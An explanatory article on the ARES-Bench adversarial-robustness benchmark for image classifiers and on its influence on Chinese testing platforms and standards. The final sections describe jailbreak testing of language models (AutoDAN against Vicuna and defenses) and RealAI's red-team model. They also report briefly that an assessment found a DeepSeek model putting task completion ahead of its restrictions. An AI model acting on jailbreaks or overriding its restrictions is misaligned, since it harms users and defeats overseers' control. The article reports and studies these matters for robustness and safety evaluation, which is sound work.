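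This matters most for ViT, the only family whose average rose. ViT-B went from 35.8% to 39.1%. Liu and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples serve as extra training data for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. But the normal ViT-B was a weak baseline, with only 75.8% clean accuracy compared with 83.6% after self-supervised training, so ordinary augmentation might have produced the same gain. Training each network twice with the same recipe, once with adversarial examples and once without, would separate the two effects.

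RobustBench's corruption tests also give mixed results. Croce and colleagues' software documentation lists an adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-50 with 36.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, an ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained networks had between 22.0% and 38.8%. But Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training helps on average across all kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, so whether there is a trade-off, and how large it is, depends on which images are averaged.

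### White-box results by architecture

All the models in the next table were adversarially trained. S, B and L stand for small, base and large. The first four columns come from ARES-Bench, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last column shows RobustBench's result for the same model and budget, where there is one.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
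| Swin-L | 79.7% | 65.9% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 59.56% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 63.9% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 58.48% |
| Swin-B | 76.6% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 57.3% | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.2% | 62.2% | 59.0% | 56.8% | 55.82% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 77.3% | 60.3% | 56.9% | 54.3% | – |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 55.9% | 52.2% | 49.7% | – |
| XCiT-L | 75.8% | 55.7% | 57.1% | 49.6% | 47.60% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 54.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | – |
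| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% | 34.1% | – |

Swin, the most robust architecture, is a Transformer that processes an image in stages, from small regions to large ones. Swin-L beat XCiT-L, the best earlier model in the comparison, by almost 13 points. The results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that adversarial training works much better on Transformers than on CNNs. ConvNeXt-L, a CNN, was only 2.2 points behind Swin-L (22 images out of 1,000) and well ahead of the Transformers ViT-B and XCiT-L.

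Later in the paper, Liu and colleagues call the best CNN, ConvNeXt, only slightly worse than the Transformers. They credit three features that ConvNeXt borrowed from Transformers, but did not test them one at a time. These features are cutting the image into patches at the start, using larger filters, and using fewer activation and normalization layers. ConvNeXt and the Transformers also went through the training data 300 times, while the ResNets went through it 95 times with a different optimizer, because some of the newer training methods did not suit ResNets.

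The training recipe probably made ResNets look somewhat worse than they are. In the same test, an earlier adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 36.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.1% for the team's own, and an earlier Wide-ResNet-50 kept 41.7%, compared with 39.3%. These differences are too small to explain the whole gap to ConvNeXt-S, which reached 54.3% with fewer parameters than either ResNet-152 or Wide-ResNet-50.

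Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found direct evidence against the importance of patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, they replaced the patch layer at the start of these networks with ordinary convolutions. This improved robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. Their ViT-B reached 54.66% under AutoAttack on RobustBench, about 5 points more than the ViT-B in ARES-Bench, though they also changed the training.

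The team repeated the white-box tests at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and Swin-L again came first with 74.7%. This budget is small for images of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly, it changes each color value by about a third of a brightness level, whereas the 2020 benchmark allowed a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels on ImageNet.

### The effect of using 1,000 images

RobustBench has tested ten of the adversarially trained models in ARES-Bench on its own fixed sample of 5,000 images. All ten scored lower than they had in ARES-Bench, by 1.9 points on average. Swin-L scored 59.56% instead of 62.3%, just under the 60% that the Tsinghua group had announced.

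The most likely reason is that the 1,000 images happened to be slightly easier than average. Most of the models also have higher clean accuracy on them than on the full validation set, for example 79.7% compared with 78.7% for Swin-L. Random sampling alone gives a figure like 62.3% a standard error of about 1.5 points. But an easy sample raises all the models' scores, and the ten models rank in the same order on both benchmarks. ARES-Bench is therefore more reliable for comparing models than for estimating any one model's robust accuracy.

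The paper also contains some numerical errors. Swin-B's accuracy under FGSM is 63.2% in one table and 73.4% in another. XCiT-L appears more accurate under 100 steps of PGD (57.1%) than under one step of FGSM (55.7%). Athalye and colleagues had listed this pattern as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, but the two smaller XCiT models show nothing similar, so a misprint or a failed run is more likely. Most of the paper's conclusions rest on the AutoAttack figures, which agree wherever they appear twice.

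### Transfer attacks

For transfer attacks, Liu and colleagues published heatmaps instead of curves. A heatmap is a grid with one cell for every pair of models. Each cell shows how well adversarial examples made on one model, the source, work against the other, the target. All five attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. MIM and DIM were already in the 2020 benchmark, and the other three also build on MIM:

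- TIM smooths the gradient, so that the perturbation depends less on the exact position of the object.
- SI-NI-FGSM combines gradients from several copies of the picture at different brightness and looks one step ahead.
- VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using ten random points near the picture.

The main heatmaps show transfer attacks made with VMI-FGSM. Among models without adversarial training, ViT resisted these attacks best, and examples made on ConvNeXt transferred best. The team suggested that ConvNeXt's gradients resemble those of both CNNs and Transformers because its design mixes the two. Examples transferred less well between CNNs and Transformers than within either group, so ConvNeXt is a good starting point for an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture. Adversarial training made models much more robust to transfer attacks, and the models that did best under white-box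 attacks generally did best under transfer attacks too.

In 2020, DIM and MIM improved on BIM on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, possibly because of image size or because the CIFAR-10 substitutes were adversarially trained. The ARES-Bench heatmaps also provide some evidence on this question. Of the four additional attacks, DIM was the most damaging to models without adversarial training, while MIM was the most damaging to adversarially trained ones. All the images came from ImageNet, so image size cannot explain why DIM lost its advantage. The type of training probably can, although ARES-Bench changed the training of the source and the target together and did not include BIM.

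### Which training methods helped

Adversarial training easily overfits, meaning that the network learns the particular attacked images it trains on better than it learns to resist attacks in general. Liu and colleagues tested several common remedies by adding them to the adversarial training of Swin-S one after another:

| Training of Swin-S | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 73.9% | 48.7% |
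| RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| RandAugment and Mixup | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| RandAugment, Mixup and label smoothing | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| The same three and weight decay of 0.1 | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| The same three and weight averaging | 76.6% | 55.6% |

RandAugment applies random transformations, such as shearing or a change of contrast. Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

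With λ = 0.7, a dog image and a truck image become one image that is 70% dog and 30% truck, and the network must predict both labels in that proportion. Label smoothing also softens the labels by moving a tenth of the probability away from the correct class. Weight decay keeps the network's parameters small. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses it as the final model.

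Mixup accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points between the first row and the last, and it also raised clean accuracy by almost 2 points. The other gains are too small to rely on. Weight averaging added 0.2 points and label smoothing 0.5, or two and five images out of 1,000. The paper also reports no repeated training runs. The harm from weight decay is a little clearer, because accuracy fell steadily as the team raised it from 0.01 to 0.1. An earlier study by the same group had found weight decay important, but on small images and with less augmentation.

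Starting adversarial training from a pretrained network did not make the result more robust. Swin-B reached 57.4% robust accuracy from an ImageNet-21K start and 57.3% from scratch. The pretrained version reached that level sooner, however, and after 100 passes through the data it was about as robust as the one trained from scratch. Starting ViT-B from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, lowered its robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%. The team's explanation is that CLIP's image network had learned to work with a text network and had to be largely rebuilt without it.

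### Coarse and fine patterns

Liu and colleagues also looked at what kind of visual information the models use. In a Fourier transform, the low frequencies carry coarse patterns such as outlines, and the high frequencies carry fine texture. Their test works as follows:

1. Take a picture that the model classifies correctly.
2. Remove all but the lowest frequencies, and show the blurred result to the model.
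3. Let through more frequencies until the model gives the right label again, and record that cutoff, *f_c*.
4. Average the smallest cutoffs over all *N′* correctly classified pictures.

$$f_{bias}=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\min f_c(x_i)$$

If a model needs a cutoff of 20 for one picture and 30 for another, its frequency bias is the average, 25. A lower number means that the model can recognize pictures from coarse patterns alone.

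Adversarial training lowered the frequency bias of every architecture, for example from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50 and from 24.9 to 20.8 for Swin-L. This is consistent with the gains on ImageNet-R and Stylized-ImageNet, where texture is an unreliable cue to an image's class. It may also explain the fog result on CIFAR-10, since fog mainly disturbs coarse patterns.

Frequency bias does not explain why one adversarially trained model is more robust than another, although the team introduced the analysis for that purpose. XCiT-L has a higher frequency bias than ResNet-50 (25.7 versus 22.8) but is far more robust, with 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack versus 34.1%. Its bias is even higher than Swin-L's without adversarial training.

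### Coverage compared with RobustBench and RobustART

The team called ARES-Bench more comprehensive than two earlier benchmarks, RobustBench and *RobustART* (2021). *RobustART*, by Tang and colleagues, studied how architecture and general training methods affect robustness on ImageNet, and included 49 human-designed architectures. It found that Transformers were more robust than CNNs, a finding that was part of the dispute ARES-Bench tried to settle.

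| | ARES-Bench | RobustBench | RobustART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets for adversarial tests | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Natural robustness | Seven shifted collections | Mainly common corruptions | Fewer shifted collections |
| Adversarial result | A curve over many budgets | One budget per ranking | Accuracy at chosen budgets |
| Training of the models | Mixed, aiming for the best results | Whatever the developers used | The same settings for all |

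The claim holds for natural robustness on ImageNet and for the range of budgets. It also held for the number of adversarially trained ImageNet models, since ARES-Bench has 19 and only ten of those in RobustBench's collection come from papers dated before 2023. But RobustBench covers more datasets and many more robust models in total. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues also expanded its natural tests with 12 corruptions that take account of a scene's depth, such as fog that thickens with distance. ARES-Bench also covers fewer kinds of attacker than the Tsinghua group's own 2020 benchmark.

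Liu and colleagues criticized *RobustART* for training all its models with the same settings, because this produced weaker models than the best available. But using the same settings makes it possible to attribute differences between models to their architecture. ARES-Bench has stronger models and is the better guide to which one to use, while *RobustART*'s approach is better suited to studying why ConvNeXt beats ResNet or how adversarial training affects natural robustness.

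### The ImageNet record and the leaderboard since 2023

The ARES-Bench models have remained near the top of RobustBench. In May 2026, these were the five best ImageNet entries in its collection of downloadable models, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Model | Year of paper | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR, Swin-L | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ARES-Bench, Swin-L | 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
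| MeanSparse, Swin-L | 2024 | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| MixedNUTS, ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 2024 | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ARES-Bench, ConvNeXt-L | 2023 | 78.02% | 58.48% |

The gap between first and second place is six images out of 5,000. MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, is arguably the more useful advance, because it gains 2.6 points of clean accuracy over the ARES-Bench Swin-L and loses about one point of robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that the full leaderboard includes a few models that are missing from the collection, so its best ImageNet figure may be higher. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's top entry had 75.28%, compared with 73.71% for the best downloadable model.

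A much larger improvement came from a model outside that collection. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a very large Transformer, ViT-g, on DataComp-1B, a set of more than a billion web images, and reported beating the previous ImageNet records under AutoAttack by 11.4 points for ℓ∞, 14.2 for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1. If the earlier ℓ∞ record was the 59.56% of the ARES-Bench Swin-L, the new one is about 71%. The Swin-L was trained on far less data, so the gain reflects scale at least as much as method, but it shows that adversarial training can exceed the plateau just below 60% on RobustBench.

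Liu and colleagues announced an online leaderboard for ARES-Bench with the paper in 2023. It is unclear whether anyone still updates it. The last recorded change to the ARES code is from October 2023. Later progress on ImageNet is easier to follow through RobustBench and individual papers.

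## Influence on robustness testing in China

The best evidence that the 2020 Tsinghua benchmark influenced a Chinese robustness test is a document that names ARES or the 2020 paper. Shared authors or institutions are weaker evidence. A similar method alone is very weak evidence, because other researchers had recommended robustness curves before the Tsinghua group did, and other Chinese groups were also building test software.

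The clearest example of outside teams using ARES is the 2021 attack competition. Entrants had to write their attacks for ARES, so teams that hadn't helped build it, such as the winners from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, worked with its code. But the Tsinghua group helped organize the contest, so it doesn't show that anyone chose ARES over another toolkit.

### Copies of ARES on Chinese code platforms

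OpenI and GitLink, two Chinese code-hosting sites, hold copies of the first version of ARES, including the README in which thu-ml cites the 2020 paper. The copies make the code easier to get in China, but they are not evidence that anyone has tested a model with it, because a single user can make such a copy in minutes.

The copies still document the first version's command for collecting the data behind a robustness curve, unlike the original repository, which now contains thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*.

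The README also lists China's National Key Research and Development Program, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and a Tsinghua institute as funders of the toolkit. Public money therefore helped pay for ARES, but a research grant doesn't commit the funder to using the results in official tests.

### Other benchmarks and test platforms

At least one later benchmark, *BlackboxBench* (2023), which tests query-based and transfer-based attacks, lists ARES in a comparison table beside CleverHans, Foolbox and ART. The entry uses the old name RealSafe, although its description mentions object detection and robust training, which are features of ARES 2.0. The listing shows that the toolkit was known, but not that *BlackboxBench* reused it.

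ARES-Bench, the Tsinghua group's own benchmark, is the only one that clearly continues the 2020 method. Liu and colleagues justified it partly by criticizing CleverHans, Foolbox and ART for offering neither the latest models nor benchmark results. ARES-Bench shows that the group kept using part of its method, but not that others adopted it.

Beihang University in Beijing developed a separate platform called Chongming, or AISafety. In *项目简介*, the university's DIG laboratory planned to go beyond benchmarking image classifiers by creating quality standards for AI algorithms, building tools to test them, and tracing the causes of defects. It also planned demonstrations in image classification, speech recognition and text sentiment analysis. Chongming's developers list more than 20 adversarial attacks, 19 kinds of noise and more than 60 computer-vision models.

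Chongming's sample files also appear in the image-testing instructions for Numbda's *AI-Testing*, a library hosted on OpenI. The library's project site is on a subdomain of Tsinghua's computer-science department, but the instructions do not mention ARES, so a connection to Tsinghua does not by itself establish a connection to the 2020 benchmark.

The example test in AI-Testing also produces a different kind of result. It attacks a ResNet-20 with FGSM and reports a measure called ALDp. DEEPSEC, the earlier platform that Carlini had criticized, used a measure of the same name, the average *L*p distortion. It covers only the *n* images on which the attack succeeded:

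$$\mathrm{ALD}_p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\|x_i^{adv}-x_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}$$

ALDp is the average size of the change to each picture, relative to the size of the original. A larger ALDp is supposed to mean that the model was harder to fool, but the average leaves out pictures on which the attack failed. If an attack fools model A on nine of ten pictures with an average relative change of 3%, and model B on one of ten with a change of 2%, model A has the higher ALDp even though the attack fooled it nine times as often.

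FGSM makes the measure even less informative. It always uses the full budget, so almost every successful adversarial image differs from its original by the same amount in the ℓ∞ norm, however robust the model is. The score therefore depends mainly on the budget the tester chooses. This weakness is specific to the example, since AI-Testing lets users choose another attack and another measure. A robustness curve would avoid the problem because it also includes images on which the attack failed.

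Sun, Chen and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology built another platform for image classifiers, described in *CANARY*, to compare attacks and fairly measure models with different structures and defenses. The Tsinghua group had tried to solve the same problem, but that is only weak evidence of influence. By 2022, work on this problem was common enough in China for Li, Sun and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha to survey the field in *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification*.

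### RealAI and the name RealSafe

RealAI began in July 2018 with support from Tsinghua's artificial intelligence institute, according to Notrice (2024) in *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*. RealAI staff co-wrote the 2020 paper, and the company also used the name RealSafe for a commercial platform that tests and strengthens AI algorithms.

In their conference slides, Dong and colleagues presented the open RealSafe as a platform for research on adversarial machine learning. The slides list only Tsinghua affiliations and do not mention a RealAI product. The shared name and staff suggest that the open code and the product had a common origin, but they do not show that the product contained the open code, used the same attacks or gave customers robustness curves. A software license notice or product manual naming the code would be much better evidence.

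The team may have renamed the code to ARES to separate it from the product, but the titles of the proposed changes in the repository don't include a reason.

RealAI has since turned to large models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. In July 2026, Ke (2026) reported in *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* that the company had raised several hundred million yuan, mainly to develop secure and trustworthy large-model systems and bring them to market. The following month, Beijing Youth Daily (2026) reported in *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* that RealAI had built a "red-team" model to attack the main large models on the market.

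RealAI thus still works on both attack and defense, which the 2020 benchmark also covered. But security companies commonly do both, so this is not evidence that RealAI's current products still use the benchmark's methods.

### National standards

China's main national standard on this subject is GB/T 42888-2023. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body issued it in August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. "GB/T" means that it is recommended rather than compulsory. According to SAMR's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), the standard covers security requirements, assessment methods and the assessment process. Companies can apply it throughout an algorithm's life, and regulators can use it as a reference in their own assessments.

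The standard's published scope, definitions and contents list don't mention any attack, perturbation budget, robustness measure or curve, and they don't list the drafters. They give no sign that the Tsinghua benchmark shaped the standard, but it may have, since the chapters on assessment methods could contain such details.

The outline shows that the standard has no normative references, which are other documents that a user must follow to comply. A company can therefore comply without consulting the Tsinghua paper or an international standard such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks.

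Much of GB/T 42888-2023 also deals with topics other than image classification. Both annexes cover recommendation services, a term that here includes systems that generate, personalize, rank, or search and filter content, as well as those that make scheduling decisions. A limit on changes to color values would often be meaningless for such services.

A later standard from Sichuan province deals with adversarial attacks more directly. The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *人工智能算法安全评估规范 编制说明* (2025) explains the drafting of a specification for assessing the security of AI algorithms. The draft has a chapter on adversarial-attack tests, then separate chapters on discriminative algorithms, such as image classifiers, and generative ones.

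A research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group led the drafting of the specification. The other drafters were two companies and a joint laboratory, and neither Tsinghua nor RealAI was among them. The drafters say they combined the structure and assessment process of the Chinese standard GB/T 42888-2023 with a 2025 national standard on evaluating deep-learning algorithms. Their drafting note does not mention ARES. It also gives no attacks, budgets or measures, so it is unclear from the note whether the specification calls for a robustness curve.

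Chinese work on AI security standards began before the Tsinghua benchmark appeared. TC 260, the national committee for information-security standards, listed China's AI security standards as of October 2019, two months before the Tsinghua preprint, in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*. The examples in the white paper's appendix came from Chinese technology companies and IBM, which suggests that foreign practice was one influence on the committee's thinking.

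The next edition, TC 260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), does list Tsinghua as a compiler, along with other universities and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime. Tsinghua therefore took part in the work, but it has many research groups, and the institutional credit doesn't identify Dong, Zhu or Su as contributors or show that they proposed robustness curves.

Beihang, whose Chongming software is a rival of ARES, has a stronger claim than Tsinghua to a direct link with government testing. Chongming's developers say that the industry ministry's platform for testing AI algorithms includes their software. This is their own account, but it describes actual adoption, which the published standards do not show for ARES.

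### Curves and pass marks

Official testers may also prefer a single figure because they have to decide whether to approve a model. A rule such as "at least 70% accuracy at 8/255" is easy to apply, but an inspector cannot tell from two crossing curves which model to approve.

A regulator could still use curves by setting pass marks at several budgets. In the earlier ten-image example, model A had 60% accuracy at 8/255 and 40% at 16/255, while model B had 80% and 0%. With a single pass mark of 70% at 8/255, B would pass and A would fail. If the regulator also required 30% at 16/255, B would fail too.

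The right marks depend on what an attacker can do. If a human guard would easily notice larger changes, B's failure at 16/255 may not matter, and the second mark would reject a useful model. The regulator would therefore have to state a threat model before choosing the budgets. It would also have to name the attacks, because otherwise a company could pass by testing against a weak one.

### Other routes to the same methods

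Chinese testers could have learned most of these methods without reading the Tsinghua paper, because CleverHans, Foolbox and ART were already available. China also had its own industrial toolbox, *Advbox*, which supports Baidu's PaddlePaddle software. It appeared in January 2020, two months before the Tsinghua repository, and its developers compared it with those three libraries and DEEPSEC.

A Chinese report that plots accuracy against perturbation budget may be following the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues rather than Tsinghua's work. Plotting accuracy against attack strength would be a stronger sign of Tsinghua influence, though the Tsinghua group dropped those plots in ARES-Bench.

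A Chinese test that runs AutoAttack at 8/255 would also resemble some of the group's later work, but only because the group had adopted Croce and Hein's attack and RobustBench's perturbation budgets.

The group's attacks may be more widely used than its benchmark. According to *Yinpeng DONG*, a Tsinghua University staff page, researchers have cited the group's MIM attack more than 3,600 times, and platforms from Google, OpenAI and IBM include it. A Chinese tester who installs IBM's toolkit may therefore run an attack invented at Tsinghua without using ARES. This would be real influence, but through an individual attack, and it wouldn't show whether the tester also plots robustness curves.

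The same page describes ARES as the first comprehensive robustness benchmark for deep-learning models. That claim is debatable because DEEPSEC, despite its faults, came out earlier in 2019.

### From image classifiers to multimodal models

Dong's staff page lists ARES with two later benchmarks for models that handle more than one kind of data. MultiTrust tests models that work with both pictures and text, and T2VSafetyBench tests models that generate video from text. Both appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. The page also mentions the AI Security Challenger Program, a competition built on these platforms and covered by the *People's Daily* and other media.

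MultiTrust tests robustness alongside truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. Like the 2020 benchmark, it compares many models on the same tasks and includes transfer attacks, which use adversarial images made on substitute models. It also tests images that are unusual for natural reasons, such as artwork. Testing both kinds of image continues the approach of ARES-Bench.

The main loss is the robustness curve, which traces how a model's accuracy falls as the perturbation grows. MultiTrust reports results task by task instead. The curve would still work for attacks on images, because a tester can limit changes to color values as before, but it has no obvious counterpart in tests of privacy or fairness. In T2VSafetyBench, the danger is what a prompt leads the model to produce, and a harmful prompt need not be a slightly altered harmless one.

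Another Tsinghua group published a toolkit whose tests resemble the 2020 benchmark but have no documented connection to it. In *AISafetyLab*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), with co-authors at Beihang, tested 13 attacks and 16 defenses on Vicuna, an open language model. The attacks were "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests that it should refuse. In its comparison with other toolkits, the team named two for jailbreaks, EasyJailbreak and HarmBench, but not ARES.

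The similarities are easy to see. The team sorted attackers by access:

| AISafetyLab | What the attacker has | Closest match in the 2020 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Parameters and gradients | White-box |
| Gray-box | Output text and its probabilities | Score-based |
| Black-box | Output text only | Decision-based |

The team also measured how often each defense made the model refuse harmless requests. Like clean accuracy, this rate shows how much a defense reduces the model's usefulness, since a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. However, attackers' access and a defense's effect on usefulness are standard concerns in security testing, so these similarities are weak evidence of influence.

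The results also show that relying on a single average is as risky for language models as for image classifiers. The jailbreak attack AutoDAN succeeded 92.0% of the time against Vicuna without a defense. Across the 16 defenses, its success rate averaged 56.4% but ranged from 0.0% to 90.0%, so a user choosing a defense needs the figure for each one. Even a defense that held AutoDAN to 0.0% might fail against an adaptive attack.

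Jailbreak tests lack the labels and the perturbation budget used in image tests. An image classifier's answer is wrong if it differs from the picture's label, but a long written answer has no such label. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each answer was unsafe, so the judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate. There is no perturbation budget because an attacker may rewrite the whole prompt. The team acknowledged that current testing sometimes gives inconsistent results and potentially unfair comparisons.

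The curve of accuracy against attack strength would be easier to adapt to language models than the curve against perturbation budget, and may be more useful. Many jailbreak attacks try one prompt after another, so a tester could plot the success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. Two models that both fail after 1,000 queries might differ greatly after 10, which would matter to a company that limits how often each customer can send requests.

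Other Chinese institutions have also moved to large models. BAAI, one of the funders of ARES, released the FlagSafe security platform in May 2026, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). The platform combines attacks on models, defenses, and studies of how models work internally. Taibo names Beihang and Peking University among the partners, but not Tsinghua. The shared funder is a weak link to ARES, because BAAI supports many projects.

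Two national standards also cover things that a robustness curve doesn't measure. SAMR's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025) groups its metrics for large models into understanding and generation. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) sets requirements for training data, models and security measures. Its annexes cover security assessment methods and the main risks in training data and generated content.

Dong now also tests models outside the university, as chief scientist of Fangcun AI. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the company's assessment of DeepSeek's 4.1 model found large safety improvements over earlier versions, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Dong told the newspaper that harm can now arise at any point while an AI system carries out a task, not only in its final output.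 A test of such a system has to record and judge a series of actions, whereas the 2020 benchmark only had to check one label per picture.
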